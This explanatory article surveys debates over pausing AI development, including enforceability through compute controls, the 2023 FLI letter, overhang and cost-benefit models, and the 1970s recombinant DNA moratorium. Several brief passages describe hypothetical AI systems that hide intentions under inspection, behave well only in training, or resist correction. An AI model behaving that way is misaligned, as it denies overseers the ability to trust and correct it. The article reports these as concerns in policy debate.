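# Calls to Pause AI Development: Can They Succeed, and Would Enforcement Require Repression?

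## What a pause is, and why people doubt it can hold

A pause, or moratorium, on AI development stops a defined kind of work on artificial intelligence until a set date or until an agreed condition is met. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have called for AI development to stop or slow down, mostly for the most capable systems, because they fear very large-scale harm. Opponents answer that information technology spreads whatever governments do, and that a state strong enough to stop it would itself be dangerous.

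### Pause, ban and slowdown

A ban has no planned end. A slowdown lets development continue at a reduced speed so that safety work can keep up. In a written agreement, a pause differs from a ban by a clause on how the restriction ends, which most proposals have neglected. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

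An AI pause could run for a fixed term, after which the parties vote on renewal. The end date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the pause to lapse could spend the term preparing a burst of development. Alternatively, the limits could loosen when a "relaxation condition" is met, such as a council of experts judging that safety methods work. This ties the pause more closely to the danger but gives governments more to disagree about. A pause with neither an end date nor a relaxation condition is in effect a ban.

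Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, expects a temporary moratorium to become a lasting one by default. People worry most about systems that might hide their intentions under inspection, and Barnett sees no current way to prove such a system safe, so a pause that required proof would continue. This is a good argument against making strict proof the condition for ending a pause. It is weaker against a pause with a fixed end date, though Barnett also warns that people with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, might keep the restriction in place.

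*Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes slowing AI development as a matter of regulatory and economic measures that need no international consensus, and a long moratorium as requiring unprecedented cooperation. Peter Barnett (2026) disagrees in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has drafted a treaty to halt AI development, and he holds that slowing takes largely the same machinery as halting, because the state must see who is training what and risks falling behind its rivals if it slows alone. The two positions are closer than they look, because Peter Barnett has in mind governments that want high assurance, and he grants that monitoring matters less under a regime of legal liability or company reports. Less demanding tools are therefore enough for a government content with somewhat slower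 progress on average, but not for one that must know nobody is cheating.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialized chips, wired together in a data center. Researchers gather text and other data, and write the algorithms that determine the model's structure and how it learns. During the training run, the chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Further training then adapts the model for use.

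Training produces a file of weights, and whoever has it can run and alter the model. Peter Barnett puts the weights of the top models that anyone can download at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used their own judgment to rate how easily a regulator could get hold of the ingredients and the finished model. "Compute" means processing power, and "excludable" means an owner can keep others from using something.

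| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute stands out because it is physical. A large AI cluster draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and a chip running one user's work cannot run another's at the same time. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied, and taking down a paper does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. This is known as the copy problem.

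Few people have the talent to advance frontier AI, and that scarcity can help a regulator. Drago's *Technocalvinism* cites a billion-dollar offer from Meta to one researcher, who refused it. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a MIRI paper, predicts that AI will automate much of the research, after which the scarcity of experts would no longer help. Sastry and colleagues also note that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly restrict how a state may govern people's talents.

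### What a restriction can apply to

Pauses, bans and slowdowns can each apply to any stage of this process. Some proposals target hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs by cutting off access to compute. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets data centers. It would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to a hostile account in the Washington Free Beacon, *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

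Other proposals forbid training runs above some number of FLOP. Finke points out that such a cap does not pause progress, since better data and algorithms let developers keep building more capable models beneath it. Peter Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If these estimates are right, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 of the same chips in three years at the low rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high rate. Because these rates apply when research is unrestricted, Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need to limit research too. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore covers both training and research.

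A rule can also restrict release, meaning the publication of a model's weights, or use. Use is harder to regulate than training because it takes far fewer chips. Peter Barnett says that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A rule on use therefore has to bind anyone with a copy and modest hardware, while a rule on large training runs binds only a small number of organizations with very large buildings. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

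### The claim that technology spreads anyway

The belief that control of this kind must fail is older than modern AI. At the first Hackers Conference in 1984, the writer and publisher Stewart Brand told Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that information "almost wants to be free", because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. *Information Wants to be Free* (Gans) quotes those words from a video recording. The famous slogan omits the "almost" and the other half of Brand's remark, that information also wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, and that the two conflict.

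John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave the political version: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Gilmore told Reagle (1999), for the *Internet Quotation Appendix*, that the line's first appearance had never been found. *First Nation in Cyberspace* (Elmer-Dewitt) quoted it in Time in December 1993, but the censors in that article were local network managers trying to suppress the raunchier discussion groups, and they had far less power than a determined government. The metaphor comes from engineering. The internet grew out of a design that cuts messages into packets and re-sends any that go missing, so that traffic survives the loss of a link.

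By 2000 an American president was using the idea to argue for trade policy. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said China's crackdown on the internet was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He also predicted that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". That is a separate claim, because a technology could spread past every barrier and still serve the state better than the citizen.

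*The future of AI is already written*, the best-known recent statement of this doubt about AI, relies little on cheap copying. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones and tends to follow soon after those are in place, whoever makes it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They estimate that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also argue that competition pushes every country to adopt a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Societies could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades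 to arrive, but they say neither condition holds for AI.

Drago calls this unfalsifiable because, whenever people forgo a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was never decisive. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The charge is partly right. The Mechanize essay does state its test in advance, but it explains away the hardest case, cloning, by its timescale, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the essay's view. The history of nuclear weapons can also be read in two ways. Barnett and colleagues list them as a failure of control, because many countries built them. Sastry and colleagues credit inspections and controls on nuclear material with helping to keep proliferation low, and liken AI chips to uranium. Both descriptions are accurate. The Mechanize essay also allows that delaying a technology may be possible even where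 forgoing it is not, which is a large concession because a pause is a delay.

Guarding weights and secrets protects against copying but not against a rival that finds the same method on its own, although that rival still needs chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a following country that advances both through its own research and by borrowing from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to borrow, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

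### The dilemma

Put together, the two objections to a pause make an argument with the following steps.

1. AI spreads as text and software do, at almost no cost and across borders.
2. A weak restriction, one that leaves this spread alone, therefore fails, because development continues elsewhere.
3. A restriction strong enough to stop the spread must reach individuals: what they compute, publish and download.
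4. A state that can reach so far into private life is a graver threat to its citizens than the technology is, since technology that spreads freely favors citizens over states.
5. So a pause is either futile or dangerous.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the starkest case that a pause would be dangerous. It argues that the global institutions needed for enforcement would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable degree. The argument that a pause would be futile appears in ordinary politics. When Sanders compared an AI pause to the arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev, The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* replied that treaties count physical objects in known places, while people can copy and redistribute what a model contains. But the same article lists hardware as a component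 of AI, and hardware is a physical object in a known place.

Finished AI models and published methods spread the way text does, but the means of making the next model do not, at least not yet.

A defender of pauses can also deny that enforcement must reach individuals. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-center AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would cost at least $100 million in rented compute, far more than almost any individual could afford. But this may not remain true. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a given policy stops working because too many actors have enough hardware to break the rules. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train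 a dangerous model, enforcement would have to reach individuals. Limits on research would reach some individuals even now, though not many. One method Peter Barnett considers is to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

Debaters defend the assumption that free diffusion favors citizens over states less often than any other, perhaps because Gilmore and Clinton made it sound self-evident. States can use the technology too, and usually have more computers. But controls on compute can also concentrate power, a risk that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposals.

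### Desirable, enforceable, attainable

*Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. They disagreed partly because "a pause won't work" can mean any of three things.

Doubting a pause may mean thinking it undesirable, so that the world would be worse off even if everyone complied. Someone can reject that view and still have doubts about a pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilization would use a good deal of restraint, and that the hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable.

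It may mean that a pause is technically unenforceable because even willing governments could not detect or stop a breach. Whether that is true depends on chips, monitoring devices and how fast algorithms improve, and the answer changes from year to year.

Or it may mean that governments will not agree to a pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* takes this view, calling the flaw in the case for a pause "not moral but political". It argues that the United States would not accept a freeze it could not verify in China, and that China would not stop while American firms held a lead.

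The last two questions affect each other, since reliable inspection can partly substitute for trust. Peter Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret program can more quickly reach the level at which development stopped, and the others have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but in any version of the model, growth in compute makes cooperation harder to sustain, so a pause that doesn't limit chip production gets harder to enforce each month.

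## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and the arguments over it

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

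Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would create regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. Other AI research could continue. The letter asks for a pause of "at least" six months but doesn't specify who would decide when it ends. It also doesn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested capping the compute used for a training run.

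### Who signed, and what the companies did

FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. By March 29, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). FLI's count later reached 31,810. Someone shared the letter before its release, and pranksters added the names of some people who had not signed to the early list.

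Many of the real signatories wanted something other than a six-month pause. When the Effective Altruism Forum held its debate on pausing that September, the organizers found nobody to defend the six-month pause as written. People had signed the letter as a compromise between stronger and weaker positions. Critics also thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run and so could have complied without slowing down.

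OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made no comment when Fortune published its article. None of the leading developers paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. FLI believed that the labs would have liked a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. If so, an open letter was a poor tool, because each lab needed assurance that the others would pause too. Although this famous public appeal did not stop AI development, it provides no evidence about enforcement, because nobody tried to enforce a pause.

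### From a pause to a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, FLI released a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute gave its reasons in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

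The coalition was unusually broad. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the first roughly 50,000 signatories. FLI has since put the total at 134,015.

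A scientist who signed the statement wrote in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Strictly, it calls for a pause with no end date, to be lifted on two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. The text does not say whose agreement would count as a consensus or how to measure public support, and a determined minority of scientists could keep the prohibition in place for a long time.

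The target also changed. In 2023 FLI set the limit at a model that already existed, so compliance would have meant stopping at once. The 2025 statement sets it at superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. This makes the statement easier to sign, because it would not affect any existing product. But a regulator would have to know in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, and the statement contains no threshold that would help.

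### The case for more time

Three months before the first letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She found it odd that they would try to design a perfectly safe superhuman machine but dismissed coordination as too ambitious.

Her case overlaps with FLI's. In the letter, the institute described labs racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". When developers learn to make models more capable faster than anyone learns to make them safe, the gap widens with each new model. Pausing capability work lets safety work catch up.

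Ordinary technologies also develop faster than the work to make them safe, and people usually fix them after the first accidents. Those who most fear AI doubt this will be possible. A system much more capable than its overseers might resist correction, leaving them no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Nate Soares of MIRI compares the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Grace notes that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, which is high for an outcome nobody could reverse.

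Institutions are slow too. FLI wanted regulators, auditors and liability rules in place before the next generation of models, and conceded that this would take longer than six months. Grace adds that time also helps in unplanned ways, because relations between countries change and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020. A one-year pause may therefore win support for a second year.

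Grace also disputes the idea that restraint is unusual. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Even without a ban, nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming discovered it. These cases are good evidence that economic value does not guarantee a technology will be developed promptly. They are weaker as an argument for restraint, because many people died of infections in the meantime.

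The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the main case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader on LessWrong replied that most new technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. That seems right, but it only shifts the burden of proof. Belrose also argues that a pause would itself make a catastrophe more likely, and her arguments for that need separate answers.

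### What happens when the pause ends

Most proposals, including FLI's, would stop large training runs but leave the chip industry alone. Belrose points out that the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end. Developers could then jump to far stronger models, skipping many smaller steps at which they would have had a chance to catch faults. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang.

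The overhang from the six-month pause FLI asked for would have been modest, but after a decade it could be enormous. At Belrose's rate, computing power per dollar would rise by about 15% in six months and 32% in a year. Algorithms improve faster than hardware. At the lowest rate that Peter Barnett reports, six months of better algorithms are worth about 1.7 times as much compute. A pause would probably lower that rate, because researchers could not test their ideas at the largest scale.

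A jump of this kind would normally take AI no further than it would have reached without a pause. The pause would still provide extra time, but developers would miss out on experience with the models in between. An overhang therefore makes a pause harmful on balance only if that experience matters more for safety than the extra time. Belrose thinks it does, because she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in ability. Someone who expects slow, steady progress to end just as badly has much less reason to worry about an overhang.

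Governments could raise the cap in stages instead of lifting it all at once. Belrose replied that the compute available to developers would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause, and that governments would be unlikely to keep to a careful schedule under political pressure. Governments could also restrict chip production, which would shrink the overhang but make the pause far more costly and harder to agree on. Grace found the argument for smooth progress plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and knew of no analysis that settled it.

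### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, depends on trial and error. Belrose argues that a pause would confine it to models that researchers can already control fairly well. In her view, this would bring back the conditions that existed before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general-purpose system to study and produced mostly theory. She says that MIRI, which led that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed.

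Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, objected that the older theory had gotten some things right. He said Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes something like the direction that later research took. The comparison also makes Belrose's case look a little stronger than it is, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 during the proposed pause, which is much more than they had before 2020. Some said at the time that GPT-4 still gave them plenty to do.

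A deeper disagreement is over what people can conclude from a model's good behavior. Training pushes a model toward answers that people rate highly, and Belrose thinks this would almost surely remove a secret hostile plan, because such a plan does nothing to improve the ratings. Her critics reply that a model could learn to behave well in training situations and still act differently elsewhere, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell such a model from one that behaves well everywhere. If Belrose is right, people learn how to make AI safe by working with stronger models, but if her critics are right, those models' good behavior could be falsely reassuring. The debate did not resolve this, and one participant concluded afterward that nearly all the disagreement over pausing came from different predictions rather than different values.

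Even if Belrose is right about feedback, her argument supports a later pause better than no pause. Several people in the debate favored waiting until AI was close to dangerous and then stopping for as long as the lead over less careful rivals allowed. Researchers would then have the best possible models to study. But developers may not recognize the moment, and a government that waits until then to start building its monitoring system will be late.

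### If only the careful stop

Belrose expects a pause in a few Western countries to drive the least cautious researchers abroad, or into illegal labs that rent hardware overseas. Other governments would invest more, hoping to get ahead. FLI answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is reasonable, but FLI had also conceded that the work it wanted done would take longer than six months, and a longer pause would give others more time to catch up.

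Supporters mostly answer that the pause should be international. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim, another participant, that large training runs should stop under a multilateral agreement. Manheim pointed to the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and to nuclear arms control, both of which achieved a lot even though not everyone complied. A government can also negotiate first and sign only if enough others do, so doubts about China, for example, are no reason to refuse talks. Others proposed a national pause as a stopgap until an agreement was ready. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that nobody can assume a stopgap will lead to a global pause.

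Grace questions whether rivals have reason to race at all. She imagines two players who each choose whether to build AI. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. If any building at all destroys everyone, building never pays, and a rival's program is no reason to start one. Grace then sets the chance of destruction at 50%. These are the average payoffs to the first player:

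| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Now each side's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Both can hold back and, unlike in an arms race, neither gains by going ahead alone.

The result depends on how likely destruction is. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. The game is still an arms race at the median researcher's estimate of 5 to 10%. But Grace invented the payoffs, and she grants that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research program. If destruction means a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk passes about 8%. Two governments with the same interests could therefore act in opposite ways because one believes the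 risk is 5% and the other 15%. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may help a pause as much as inspecting its data centers.

In a second model of Grace's, one side's safety research can also protect the other. In one example, an unsafe system carries only a 7% risk of doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of one player's safety work also protects the rival. That player's best strategy is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because the rival's victory is then much safer than the player's own would have been in a race. The numbers are again made up, but the example shows that racing may not be the best choice even if a rival will build the system anyway.

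### What a year of delay costs

If advanced AI could cure diseases or slow aging, it could have saved some of the people who would die during a pause. Grace lists wanting to live to see these benefits among the less altruistic motives for opposing a slowdown. But the people who would die deserve to be counted, and a rough count is easy.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths on arrival, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count, all of them equally. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now and *q* the risk after a one-year pause. Going ahead kills an expected share *p* of humanity. Pausing costs 0.75% during the year and then a share *q* of those who remain.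 The two choices are equally good when

*p* − *q* = 0.75% × (1 − *q*)

For small risks, this means that a year's pause must lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 10%, the pause must reduce it to 9.3%, removing about a fifteenth of it. If it starts at 1%, the pause must reduce it to 0.25%, removing three-quarters. If the risk is already below 0.75%, even eliminating it would not justify a year's delay. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which is often the first thing people who disagree about pausing disagree about.

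Each assumption can be changed in turn:

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in risk that repays a one-year pause (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| A catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 1.5 |
| Other dangers, which AI would remove, have a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone | 0.85 |
| AI would add ten years to a life, and an average person has 40 left without it | 0.15 |
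| Extinction also costs one future life for each person now alive | 0.38 |
| Extinction also costs 99 future lives for each person now alive | 0.0075 |

In the row for ten extra years, someone who dies during the pause loses ten years of life, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses 50.

The largest change comes from counting future people, because extinction would prevent their lives, while a pause would only postpone them. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile. Waiting still carries some risk if the world faces other threats to its survival that AI would remove. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers only the risk from AI and the risk from these other threats. In that model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk the other threats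 would add during that year. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a few percent risk of disaster.

A slow rollout of AI would do little to reduce the number of deaths resulting from a pause. If AI needed 20 years to bring deaths down, a one-year pause would delay the whole schedule by a year, and roughly one year's worth of deaths that AI would have prevented would still occur. Any medical progress that continued during the pause would reduce that number. FLI would have left most AI work alone, and Grace thinks narrower systems could do much for medicine and longevity.

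The overhang also affects how many deaths can be attributed to a pause. If developers make up half of the lost time after a one-year pause, AI arrives only six months late, and the pause leads to half as many deaths as a full year's delay would. Opponents can't consistently warn of a strong rebound and also count a full year of deaths, because a stronger rebound means a shorter delay.

### Bostrom's answer: hurry, then pause briefly

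Bostrom's conclusion is much less favorable to long pauses. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

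The 97% has drawn the most attention, but it says little about pauses, because a pause is not a decision never to build. Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. In it, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
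|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety work goes very fast, because it is soon finished, and often short when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when safety work goes at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

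These figures rest on a simplification that favors haste. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom has 2.5% of them die every year from the start. The actual figure is 0.75%, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die later. This matters a great deal. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the yearly death rate before AI, *n* the rate after it, and *r* the speed at which the risk falls. When safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, Bostrom's death rate puts this threshold at about 19%. With the actual death rate it is 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait then grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but it is still a matter of years. For a starting risk of 5% the advice remains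 to launch at once.

Other assumptions also change how long people should wait. If they value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it, the wait in the table's top row rises from 14.3 years to 75.8. Making life after AI twice as good shortens the waits again. In a version with both of these changes and some aversion to risk, people who face a 50% risk that AI kills everyone, and who cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, should wait 8.4 years and then launch with the risk at 20.6%.

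Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a further model, in which safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, the length of the two fast stages. Bostrom assumes this burst of progress rather than deriving it from the model, and he relies on much the same intuition as Belrose, that people learn most from the real thing.

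Some readers rejected the whole approach. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic pointed out that a calculation based on expected deaths treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, and so would justify killing almost everyone to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom answered that the simple model was not meant to show what risk is acceptable. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he added that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Many existing people wouldn't either, since they care about their grandchildren and the world after them.

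Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse the next one. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military. He is most comfortable with a leading company spending its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and expires when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, less than the six FLI asked for in 2023. A longer pause would need government powers, which could become permanent.

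## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1976

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with genes, and as far as anyone knows they all did. No government ordered this pause or took new powers to enforce it. Most of the work resumed within a year or two, under safety rules that grew looser as evidence came in. A later attempt to restrain the editing of human embryos' genes was less successful because one scientist ignored it.

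### The experiments that stopped

Scientists make recombinant DNA in the laboratory by cutting DNA from different sources with an enzyme that leaves matching ends, then joining the pieces. They put the result into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, as Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*.

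SV40 causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria. An escaped strain might have spread tumor genes among people. Nobody could say how likely this was. Millions of people had received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccines, apparently without harm. Berg gave up the experiment, but his decision did not bind other researchers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, others were soon asking for materials to do the same kind of work.

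Biologists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked only for care with a third type, which put animal genes into bacteria. It admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. It wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and called an international meeting for early 1975.

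Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The letter provided for no inspections, so strictly this means only that no violation became known.

### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether the pause should end. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) counts 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers among them. The organizers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards in proportion to the estimated risk:

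| Risk | Type of experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and probably slight | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism, but probably not a more harmful one | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Could well create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
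| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The conference still ruled out some experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs. Its main new idea was biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would matter much less.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that stronger containment of one kind could sometimes make up for weaker containment of the other. Experiments with unsorted DNA from primates required either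 a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. No EK3 strain existed yet, so only the few P4 laboratories could do these experiments.

Some work with animal viruses, which the 1974 letter had halted, could now resume under the same strict conditions. Adding genes for very potent toxins remained forbidden, as did spreading drug resistance that might make a useful medicine less effective. NIH's reasoning helps explain the difference. A foreign gene usually slows a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that, at one generation an hour, a strain growing 10% more slowly than its competitors would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million in little more than a week. A resistance gene can instead help its carrier spread.

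NIH soon loosened its rules. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, experts at a June 1977 meeting agreed that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered the requirements in December 1978 and created a procedure for further changes, with public comment and an open committee vote. In 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). Two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

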